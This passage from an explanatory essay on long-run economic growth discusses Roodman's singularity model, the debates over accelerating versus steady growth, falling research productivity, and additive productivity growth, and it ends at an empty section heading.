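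Roodman finished the paper in June 2020, so its fitted equation can now be compared with several years of actual growth. Without random shocks, the equation implies growth of nearly 10% a year by 2026 and output about 80% above its 2019 level. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) puts world growth at 3.3% in 2024 and projects similar rates for 2025 and 2026. Even without the pandemic, seven years of growth at 3.3% would have raised output by only 26%.

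This shortfall doesn't refute the model, because the model's random shocks are so large that a run of slow years is well within its range. Roodman estimates that, at the present size of the economy, growth in a single year typically differs from its expected value by about ten percentage points. But annual world growth stayed between about −1% and 7% from 1951 to 2019, and the model doesn't explain this steadiness.

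Roodman found a similar problem in the longer record by fitting the model, for each date, to earlier data only and simulating many possible values for the next observation. If the model were right, the actual values would fall evenly across the simulated range, in no particular order. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were low. The model captures the difference between ancient and modern growth, but it underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it in recent decades.

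### A date that keeps moving

The recent shortfall has postponed the predicted explosion. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047, so in both cases the explosion was about 30 years after the data ended. Some earlier fits predicted dates that have already passed. The hyperbola fitted to world GDP up to 1973 reached infinity in 1987, and one that Hanson fitted for comparison reached it in 2004. Johansen and Sornette estimated a date of 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2000).

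Roodman's date also depends on the choice of data. Adding the million years before 10,000 BCE, or using annual figures after 1950, gives dates between 2041 and 2073. The date is less sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman cut the oldest estimates by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, it moved only to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. Applying the model to other quantities changes the date much more, to a median of 2175 for population and 2028 for income per person, though Roodman considers the model less suitable for both.

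The fitted model gives a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never explodes, although Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The economy could avoid an explosion only by collapsing almost totally, because decay outweighs growth only when annual output is below about $70 million, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. This probability holds only if the equation is correct and its constants never change. The chance that either condition fails is vastly greater than 10⁻⁶⁹, so the figure does not measure the real chance of avoiding an explosion.

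### A long acceleration or a single transition

Roodman's statistical test compares accelerating growth with a constant growth rate throughout history and firmly rejects the constant rate, which few people defend. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel compares acceleration with a more plausible alternative, a single large rise in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He concludes that the single rise fits the evidence at least as well.

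Garfinkel tested the population figures up to 1700 with an equation like Roodman's, in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power b. The estimate of b lay roughly between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, so the figures do not rule out steady exponential growth before industrialization. It excludes 1, the value under the hypothesis Garfinkel set out to test, that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy.

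Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity. Most of Garfinkel's range is positive, so rejecting a value of 1 leaves the possibility of a singularity open. This is correct, but how soon a singularity would come depends heavily on B. The following figures start from the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019:

| Value of B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for all later doublings |
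|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 19 years |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 41 years |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 82 years |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 265 years |
| 0 | 1 | endless |

If B were 0.1, growth would still be accelerating, but hardly anyone alive now would notice. Evidence that B is positive is therefore far from enough to show that growth will explode this century.

Christiano defended continuous acceleration for its simplicity. A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's preferred formula has eight such numbers, while Roodman's has four, including one for the size of the shocks. Christiano also argued that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 very badly, because the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one steady level to another.

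Garfinkel answered that a transition doesn't have to look like a sum of exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly between countries. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably also raised population after 1500, a one-off gain that could look like part of a trend. He thinks growth in each earlier era was more likely to be irregular, with a rough upper limit, than to follow a neat mode.

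They also disagreed about what could cause a sudden change. Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including their energy sources, education, transport, institutions and use of organised research. Christiano replied that a long list makes gradual change more likely, unless something made all these things change together. Garfinkel offered one possible explanation from the economic historian Robert Allen. A trade boom raised wages in England, where coal was cheap, and this made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. The new machines and skills then made further invention easier. Christiano was less interested in that final step than in the growth before it, because a forecaster would want to predict the earlier acceleration too.

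One of Christiano's arguments needs only simple arithmetic. If output grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have produced about 13,000-fold growth. Roodman's series shows only about 50-fold, so growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. But the argument depends on unreliable early population figures. If output only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same rate would have given about 100-fold growth over those ten thousand years, which is hard to rule out with such poor data.

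Evidence from the past few decades is much better, and it favours a completed transition. If B were still about 0.55, growth should have risen substantially as output grew about ninefold between 1960 and 2019, but it did not. Christiano acknowledged that the recent slowdown is unlikely under continuous acceleration. However, these decades are only one period, and a completed transition would not rule out another transition.

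In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what would follow if Garfinkel is right. His best guess is that the past fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data showed otherwise, he would replace Roodman's projection with something like Hanson's, which also allows explosive growth this century. He thinks his conclusions would still hold, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker.

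That may understate the loss, because Roodman's projection uses a pattern that supposedly operated throughout the record, so every part of the record could provide evidence for it. Hanson's projection requires the growth modes to follow a regular sequence, and two jumps are very little evidence for such a sequence. Karnofsky himself says there are no very strong reasons to expect a particular pattern. Without the long acceleration, the case for a change this century has to rest mostly on other evidence.

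### Davidson's adjustments

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, came to trust the model's projections less after studying it closely, partly because it overestimates world growth over the past 60 years and growth in income per person at the frontier over the past 120. Anyone who had relied on it in recent decades would have had to keep postponing the date at which they expected explosive growth.

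Davidson also measured how much the 7% starting rate matters. To get from the frontier rate of about 2% a year to 24%, growth would have to double between three and four times. By starting at 7%, the model skips nearly two of these doublings, which are also the ones that should take longest. The original model has a median date of 2043 for growth of 30% a year. Davidson adjusted it in rough ways to start from more realistic rates:

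| Growth rate in 2020 | Median date for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| About 7%, as in the original model | 2043 |
| 3.5%, recent world growth | About 2075 |
| 2%, recent frontier growth | 2110 or later |

The adjusted versions show that the result "this century" depends on the starting growth rate. Davidson doesn't claim that these versions are better, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. Because catch-up growth is temporary, the frontier rate is probably the safer choice for a projection over many decades.

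Another objection is that the model in effect assumes that a feedback between output and population still operates. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. Davidson argues that this feedback largely broke down after about 1880, as birth rates fell even though people were getting richer. Davidson would trust the projection only if something restored the feedback, and the model cannot predict when that would happen. Davidson takes the model as evidence that growth could accelerate dramatically, but gives little weight to its dates.

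### Explosion, implosion and instability

Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite in 2047 either. He treats the singularity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. For example, new inventions take time to spread, but in the equation each improvement raises growth everywhere at once. Delays would prevent infinite output, but the economy could still become enormous. People might also save, spend or have children differently when change is rapid, while the model keeps their behaviour fixed.

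Natural resources could change the outcome more radically. Roodman simulated an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all help produce output, and output helps each of them grow. He then added a stock of resources that slowly renews itself but shrinks as production rises. At first the growing stock helped the economy and brought the explosion in output forward by about a thousand years. Once output soared, it used up resources much faster than they could recover, and the feedback that had caused the explosion then pushed production down to zero.

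Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration, so the simulation doesn't estimate how likely a collapse is. It also leaves out attempts to conserve or replace resources. Its purpose is to show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting endless growth.

An earlier pair of simulations, without depletion, shows how sensitive such an economy can be to its starting point. In one, the initial stocks of technology, capital and skills were each 0.03117 units, and the economy barely changed for centuries before exploding around 1800. In the other, each stock started about 0.3% lower, at 0.03107, and the economy declined instead.

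Roodman concludes from such results that the human economy may be much less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could surge, crash or do both. This conclusion is more modest than a forecast for 2047, but it still assumes strong feedback between output and everything that produces it. If population no longer rises with income, or if new ideas become hard enough to find, the economy could be far more stable than it is in Roodman's simulations.

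## Why growth might accelerate or stay steady in theory

A curve fitted to past output is better evidence about the future if there is a known reason for the economy to follow it. Economists have a good theory of why growth sped up for most of history. The same theory explains why the acceleration could stop, but it does not explain as well why growth at the frontier has been so steady since.

### Why more people find more ideas

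The theory starts from the fact that ideas, unlike most other goods, are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A computer helps one worker at a time, so a million workers need a million computers. But a programmer needs to write a spreadsheet program only once for a million people to use it, an example from *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021).

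A firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, and it can reuse the old design for free. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. The economist Paul Romer made this point central to growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for the work.

Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will make twice as many inventions.

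For most of history, inventions also increased the population, because better farming fed more children. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested this by comparing countries before 1500. As the theory implies, places with better technology or more productive land had denser populations but not clearly higher incomes, though income estimates for those centuries are very rough.

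The demographer Ronald Lee combined the two effects in a single model in 1988. In his model, people produced technology that could support a larger population, so population and technology each sped up the growth of the other. Kremer simplified Lee's model and tested it against the population record.

### The loop in three equations

Suppose output is Y = A·N^α, where A is the level of technology and N is the population. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last and α is below 1. Population grows whenever people have more than they need to subsist, which keeps pushing income per person, Y/N, back to the same level. That requires

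growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology allows the same land to support about 3% more people. The other half of the loop is Kuznets's point about inventors,

growth rate of A = g·N

where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two together gives

growth rate of N = g·N / (1 − α)

This is the simplest form of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to size. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed a very similar relationship, while Kremer derived it from assumptions about invention and food. In Kremer's data, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

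The prediction that growth accelerates is more robust than the prediction of a singularity. Lee's equations also make growth speed up, but Roodman points out that their solutions never reach infinity at a finite date.

Ideas might also get harder to find as technology advances. We can allow for this by dividing the growth rate of A by A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. Population growth still accelerates as long as β is less than 1/(1 − α). That limit is 3 if α is two-thirds, and 10 if land matters much less and α is 0.9. Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the modern American economy, but nobody has measured it for ancient farmers. If β was also about 3 for them, harder ideas could have removed the acceleration if α was two-thirds, but not if it was 0.9.

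If ideas can travel between countries, the theory doesn't imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. It is therefore consistent with China and India having been populous and poor for much of the modern era. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, not because Belgians invented most of them. A fair test of the theory would compare societies that could not learn from one another.

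### Regions separated by rising seas

The end of the last ice age provided such a test. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions then had almost no contact until after 1492. If they began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

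In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as boomerangs and spear-throwers. Kremer also compared population densities with those the equation gives if it is set to match the Old World:

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² in 1500 | People per km² from the equation |
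|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, fits the pattern too. Its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four inhabited regions would have had a one in 24 chance of ending up in this order. But this doesn't show why land area mattered. A larger landmass usually has more climates and more plant and animal species that people can domesticate, which would help its inhabitants even if the number of inventors made no difference. Four or five regions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

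The equation fits the numbers less well than the ranking. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density, and that estimate is already at the low end of the published range. Matching the Old World also requires population to raise growth more than six times as strongly as in Kremer's world data. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and errors in the population estimates for 10,000 BC.

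Tasmanians also lost the ability to make bone tools, which their ancestors had used. This is consistent with the idea that small groups struggle to preserve knowledge, but it doesn't fit an equation in which technology can only improve. The regional evidence supports a link between population and technology, but is much weaker support for the exact proportionality in the equation.

### How the loop opened

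The loop could not continue indefinitely. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person had to rise. In Kremer's fuller model, higher incomes at first speed up population growth and later slow it, even without famine or environmental collapse. One reason is that parents who earn more give up more income when they spend time raising children. Education also tends to reduce family size.

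The blogger Scott Alexander used this reasoning in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) to explain why growth in world output stopped accelerating around 1960. More output once meant more food, which supported more people and so more researchers. Modern economies turn extra output into higher incomes and more machines, such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but can't invent anything. Growth could accelerate again if machines could do research.

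Alexander also suggests that total output stayed on its old growth path through the Industrial Revolution. In this account, output began to grow faster than the population could, so for the first time the gains mostly made people richer.

The essay's chart of doubling times makes the path of growth look tidier than it was. It plots time as the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the most recent decades. Counting back from 2100 instead would squeeze those decades together and make the change around 1960 much less obvious. But the world's growth rate did stop rising at about that time, so the break isn't entirely an effect of how the chart is drawn.

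The explanation is also incomplete, because the number of researchers kept growing quickly after population growth slowed. In OECD countries it rose by 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003, according to Jones. If economic growth depended only on the number of people looking for ideas, it should have kept accelerating. The missing part may be that ideas have become harder to find.

### Growth that depends on more researchers

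Jones's theory, called semi-endogenous growth, takes this difficulty into account. In a simple version, income per person is proportional to technology, A, and

growth rate of A = c·R / A^β

where R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. Growth can be steady only if R and A^β grow at the same rate, which means that technology must grow at 1/β times the growth rate of R. Jones uses a value of one-third for this fraction. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by about 0.3% a year.

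Doubling income takes eight times as many researchers. To keep income growing at 2% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 6% a year. The world has perhaps 10 million researchers now, so after about 115 years it would need more researchers than there are people alive today.

American income per person has nevertheless grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones roughly divides that growth into five parts:

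| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | Waste can't fall below zero |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | It lasts only as long as population grows |

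More than 80% of recent growth therefore came from changes that must eventually stop. The exact split is uncertain, since Jones assumed the fraction was one-third and only roughly estimated the gains from better use of talent. Even if the fraction were two-thirds, 1% growth in researchers would support only 0.7% growth in income.

The temporary sources of growth could last a long time. Only one or two people in a thousand work in research, and many talented people in China, India and elsewhere have never had the chance to do it. Jones calculates that increasing the number of researchers to three to seven times its current level would eventually raise income by 44% to 91%. If half of that gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

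### A growing, constant or shrinking population

In the long run the share of people in research has to level off, and the number of researchers can then grow only as fast as the population. Suppose that β is 3 and that new ideas now raise income by 1% a year. Jones's equation then gives three very different futures:

| Number of researchers | Income after 100 years | Income after 1,000 years | Growth in the long run |
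|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 1.8 times today's | 40 times today's | 0.33% a year |
| Stays constant | 1.6 times today's | 3.1 times today's | Keeps slowing towards zero |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.4 times today's | 1.6 times today's | None |

Income keeps rising with a constant population because people keep finding new ideas, but each improvement takes longer than the last. If the population shrinks, the flow of new ideas declines so quickly that income never passes a fixed ceiling. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

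A shrinking population puts a ceiling on income even if ideas don't get harder to find. In Romer's original model, β is zero, so a constant population is enough for steady growth forever. But if the population shrinks by 1% a year, income levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. With the values of β that fit modern data, Jones finds a ceiling 60% to 90% above today's income.

Delay could make a population decline hard to reverse. Jones considers a government that wants the best outcome for present and future generations and can influence how many children people have. If it acts early, it chooses a growing population, partly because more people produce more ideas. If it waits too long, the flow of new ideas becomes so small that this benefit almost disappears, and it may choose to let the population keep shrinking.

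Better education is unlikely to make up for a falling population, since each generation has to learn from the beginning and can spend only so many years in school. A more serious objection is that low birth rates may not last. Groups that have many children become a larger share of the population. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, which has averaged more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If children raised in large families tend to have large families themselves, the population could start growing again.

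Even the 1% population growth in the table can't continue for long. After 1,000 years of it there would be more than 170 trillion people, while 1% decline would leave fewer than 400,000. In this theory, steady income growth must eventually end because population growth does, even if there is no limit to what people can value. But the three futures are still quite similar after a century, so the theory is no reason to expect a sudden change soon.

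### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman points out that accelerating growth and decline are easy to derive in standard growth theory, but steady growth appears only if economists assume it. In Robert Solow's standard model, for example, technology improves at a constant rate that the model doesn't explain.

If output affects the growth of every input, as in Roodman's simulations, growth rates almost always rise without limit or fall until only decay remains. Likewise, in the equation Roodman fitted to world output, growth is steady only if B, which measures how the growth rate responds to the size of the economy, is exactly zero.

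Jones replies that population is a natural source of steady growth. People, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so assuming a constant percentage growth rate is reasonable for population even if it would be arbitrary for ideas. Roodman answers that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant.

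Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world, which weakens that comparison. Jones can point to the growth of education and research, which made up for slower population growth. But then several temporary trends must have combined by chance to keep growth roughly steady for more than a century. Biology doesn't remove the puzzle either, because it explains exponential population growth only when the birth rate is fixed, and people have chosen to have fewer children.

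Roodman's framework allows steady growth if some inputs grow at a constant rate regardless of output. Whether growth naturally accelerates therefore depends on whether output still affects every input, and it no longer affects population as it once did. The lack of a good theory of steady growth is a reason to be less confident that steady growth will continue, but only a weak reason to expect explosive growth.

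### The Industrial Revolution as a change of regime

Economists developed unified growth theory to explain the long period of near-constant incomes, the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates with one model. Roodman considers Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 version perhaps the most comprehensive.

In this theory, technology at first improves slowly, and almost all the gains go into supporting a larger population, which makes technology improve faster. Eventually it improves fast enough to make education much more valuable, so parents choose to have fewer children and spend more on teaching each one. Better-educated workers help technology advance, while smaller families allow incomes to rise. The way the economy works therefore changes fairly abruptly, even though the process behind the change is gradual.

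This account fits Garfinkel's view that growth rose in a single transition. It doesn't imply a singularity, because the change that makes people rich also stops population from growing ever faster. Kremer objected in 1993 that theories with sharp breaks treat most of history as stagnation, despite inventions such as the wheel, the plough and the compass. Galor and Weil's theory largely avoids this criticism because, in that theory, technology keeps improving before the transition.

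The theory can explain how modern growth began, but it has more difficulty explaining why that growth would last. For growth to stay steady with a constant population, a constant amount of education would have to keep improving technology by the same percentage every year, which is unlikely if ideas are getting harder to find.

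## Slowing growth and falling research productivity in rich countries

Growth in the richest economies looks steady when averaged over a century or more, but it has been slower since about 1970 than in the decades before, while spending on research has risen greatly. Many economists conclude that long-term growth in these economies is slowing, though they disagree about the cause and about whether the slowdown is permanent.

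### Growth rates since 1950

Maddison's 2001 estimates of growth in output per person show how widespread the slowdown was:

| | 1950–1973 | 1973–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5% a year | 2.0% a year |
| Western Europe | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Japan | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| World | 2.9% | 1.3% |

Europe and Japan slowed the most because their catch-up growth was ending. Japan's output per person was about a fifth of America's in 1950 and more than two-thirds by 1973, so it had much less left to copy. The American figures are a better guide to growth at the technological frontier. American output per person grew by roughly 1.3% a year between 2000 and 2024, compared with about 1% or less in Japan and the largest economies of western Europe. But the American slowdown has partly reversed, with growth of about 1.7% a year since 2015, the same as the average since 1820.

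Growth in world output has slowed too. In the series used by the Center on Long-Term Risk, output grew by 5.9% a year around 1965, 4.4% in 1980, 4.0% in 1997 and 3.5% in 2012. The IMF's estimate for 2025 is also 3.5%, so the decline may have paused.

Economists who study technology usually look at total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Official figures may understate it when firms are investing heavily in software, because much of the work of installing and learning new systems doesn't count as output. Standard American figures could be too low by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, according to one estimate described in the International Productivity Monitor (2026). The same research found much smaller effects in Europe and Japan, so mismeasurement of this kind can't explain the slowdown there.

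### Gordon's and Vollrath's explanations

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional. American output per hour grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Gordon attributes the faster growth of the middle period to inventions such as electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicines, which changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. Once every house has a tap, for example, the time saved by not carrying water from a well can't be gained again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, but today's airliners are about as fast as those of 1958. Concorde, which flew at about twice the speed of sound, left service in 2003.

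People can adopt any invention only once, however, so Gordon's argument also requires later inventions to matter less. Gordon thinks computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life and raised productivity growth only briefly, between about 1994 and 2004. This is a plausible reading of the past 50 years, but we can infer little from one unusually good century about how often such groups of inventions occur. Gordon forecast that American output per person would grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040, but so far it has grown about twice as fast.

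In *Fully Grown*, the economist Dietrich Vollrath explains why American growth slowed after 2000. Output per person grew by about 2.25% a year in the second half of the twentieth century and by 1% a year from 2000 to 2016. Vollrath attributes 0.8 of the lost 1.25 percentage points to slower growth in the number of workers per person and in their education and experience. Families had become smaller and the population was ageing, largely because people were richer and women had more choice about work and children. He attributes another 0.2 points to a shift in spending towards services. Productivity rises slowly in services such as teaching and nursing, where much of what customers pay for is the worker's time, and people spend more on these services when goods become cheaper.

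Vollrath therefore regards most of the slowdown as a sign of success. The remaining 0.25 percentage points, from workers changing jobs and moving house less often, are harder to see as success. His explanation also has different implications from Gordon's. An ageing population reduces growth while the share of people in work is falling, but that effect ends when the share stabilises. Clancy points out in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that causes like the shift to services have little to do with technological progress, so slower TFP growth doesn't necessarily mean that invention has slowed.

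### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure invention more directly. They used the relationship

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

and divided the growth rate by the number of researchers to get research productivity. The effective number of researchers isn't a headcount. It is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, or the number of people the money could hire if it all went on salaries. In Clancy's example, an industry that spends $20 million when scientists earn $20,000 has 1,000 effective researchers. It still has 1,000 if both figures quadruple.

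In the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years or so to keep growth constant. Most of the fall in productivity comes from the increase in researchers, since the growth rate fell by less than half.

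Case studies avoid some of the problems of measuring a whole economy. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a growth rate of 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research aimed at raising them grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

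In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, they found more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985, but just over one in 2006. The link between research and results is weaker here than for chips, because death rates also depend on smoking, screening and how quickly hospitals adopt new treatments.

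### Disputes about effort and output

Estimates of the fall in research productivity depend on which research is counted. Clancy reports that total American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from around 100 bushels to 150. The growth rate of yields therefore fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. On these figures, research productivity fell by a third, far less than Bloom and colleagues found by counting research on particular crops. If progress is measured in bushels added per year instead of percentage growth, research productivity did not fall.

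In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, although a new crop variety may take decades to develop and spread. They also point out that knowledge goes out of date. If pests adapt to a resistant variety, for example, breeders must do new research just to maintain yields. The delay alone can't explain a long decline, because counting researchers from 20 years earlier lowers every year's total by the same proportion if effort grows at a steady rate. Work that only prevents losses is a better explanation, but it still means a given rise in yields takes more research than it used to.

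Adjusting for prices is also difficult. Dividing R&D spending by wages works well if research consists mainly of people's time. If laboratories spend much of their money on computers that keep getting cheaper, this method understates how much research they can do, and the true fall in research productivity is even larger. Price indexes that miss improvements in quality also make growth look too slow, but these errors are much too small to explain the fall in research productivity across the whole economy. For research productivity to have stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, productivity growth would also have had to rise 23-fold, to well over 20% a year, so adding even 1.6 percentage points to measured growth would hardly matter.

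Researchers may also have become less able on average as the profession expanded. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, mostly because many more people go to college. They estimated the newcomers' ability by looking at people who changed jobs. Those who left research had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession were less productive than its average member. They estimate that average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. This explains a factor of two, a small part of the 41-fold fall in research productivity, though the 41-fold figure covers three more decades. The effect stops once the share of people in research stops rising. Allowing for this nearly doubles the long-run growth rate that semi-endogenous models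 predict, adding half a percentage point a year in one of them.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It measures ideas separately from growth by linking American patents to census records of every private employer from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% later got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s the figure was 4.8%. Patents per dollar fell among publicly listed companies, but these companies account for a shrinking share of all patents.

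Patents could have become more trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Firms now produce about three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth hasn't weakened, but the part of firms' growth that their own patents don't explain has shrunk. The article attributes this decline to markets in which the most productive firms gain customers from weaker rivals less readily than before, though it is unclear why that happened.

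These findings conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues less than the titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per unit of research, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose the world has 1,000 equally useful ideas and each researcher adds one a year. Ten researchers then increase the stock by 1%. When there are 2,000 ideas, the same ten researchers increase it by only 0.5%, although each still adds one a year. For growth to stay constant with a constant number of researchers, each must produce more ideas every year. So patents per researcher could hold steady, or rise a little, while research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it kept falling.

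### Whether science has become less disruptive

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by how later work cited them. A paper's score moves towards 1 when later authors cite it without citing the works in its reference list, which suggests that it replaced them. The score moves towards −1 when they cite both, which suggests that the paper built on earlier work. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field.

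A 2024 reanalysis by Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the decline to gaps in the data. A paper with no recorded references scores 1, because nobody can cite references that the database doesn't list. Most of these papers did have references. Such entries were common among older papers but became rarer as record-keeping improved, which lowered the average score. Holst and colleagues also showed that even random citations would produce a similar decline if these entries stayed in the data. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a meaningful decline remains when the entries are excluded, but the original figure of more than 90% is no longer good evidence about science.

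Other signs of a slowdown don't depend on this score. Clancy notes that before the 1970s nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in science went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half now. This might mean that recent discoveries are less important, or that discoveries wait longer for a prize because science has grown while the number of prizes has stayed fixed. The variety of phrases in the titles of scientific papers, a rough measure of how many topics scientists are exploring, rose for most of the twentieth century and has declined since 2005. These measures are all indirect, but most of them suggest a slowdown.

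### Growth by constant amounts

Economists describe the slowdown as a puzzle partly because they expect productivity to grow exponentially. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argues that it has instead grown by roughly the same amount each year. If so, the percentage rate should fall as the level rises, and there is no slowdown to explain in the United States. Productivity in the euro area, however, has fallen behind even this slower path since the late 1990s.

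Jones, López-Salido and Philippon tested the idea further in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). (Callum Jones, an economist at the Federal Reserve, is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) Since 1947, American TFP has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. That yearly increase was 1.25% of the total after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. A straight line fitted to the years up to 1983 predicted the next 36 years well, while an exponential curve fitted to the same years ended far too high. In ten-year forecasts for 23 countries, the exponential's errors were 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's, although Ireland was an exception. A separate test on China was inconclusive.

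A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays the objections that a straight line may do better on recent data because of how the models treat random errors, and that exponentials do better over longer periods. Jones and colleagues partly answer these objections by comparing only the size of the forecast errors, and the straight line still has smaller errors. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out a curve that bends upwards slightly.

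The longer record is a greater problem for forecasting. Philippon finds that the amount added to productivity each year changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In the American data, it more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. A series of straight lines, each much steeper than the last, looks like acceleration over centuries, and the model cannot predict the next change. If productivity now grows by 1% a year, another jump as large as the American one would raise growth to about 3.5%.

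Without a jump, additive growth would change every long extrapolation. The following figures start from productivity growth of 1% a year and compare three paths:

| Growth from now on | Productivity after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 2.7 times today's | 21,000 times |
| Constant yearly amount | 2 times | 11 times |
| Rate halves every 50 years | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |

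If productivity grew by a constant amount each year, it would be only 83 times its present level after the 8,200 years in Karnofsky's atoms calculation. Output per person would rise by more than that, because richer societies build up more machines and buildings, but it would rise hundreds of times, not 10⁷⁰ times. Because the percentage rate would keep falling, growth could continue indefinitely without approaching any limit set by atoms. Over the next few decades, the three paths remain close enough that ordinary fluctuations could hide the difference.

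Research productivity can fall even if growth is additive. If the economy gains the same amount each year while research effort rises 20-fold, each researcher adds about a twentieth as much as before in absolute terms. Jones and colleagues distrust such comparisons because formal R&D spending leaves out much of the work of innovation.

### Whether world growth has already peaked

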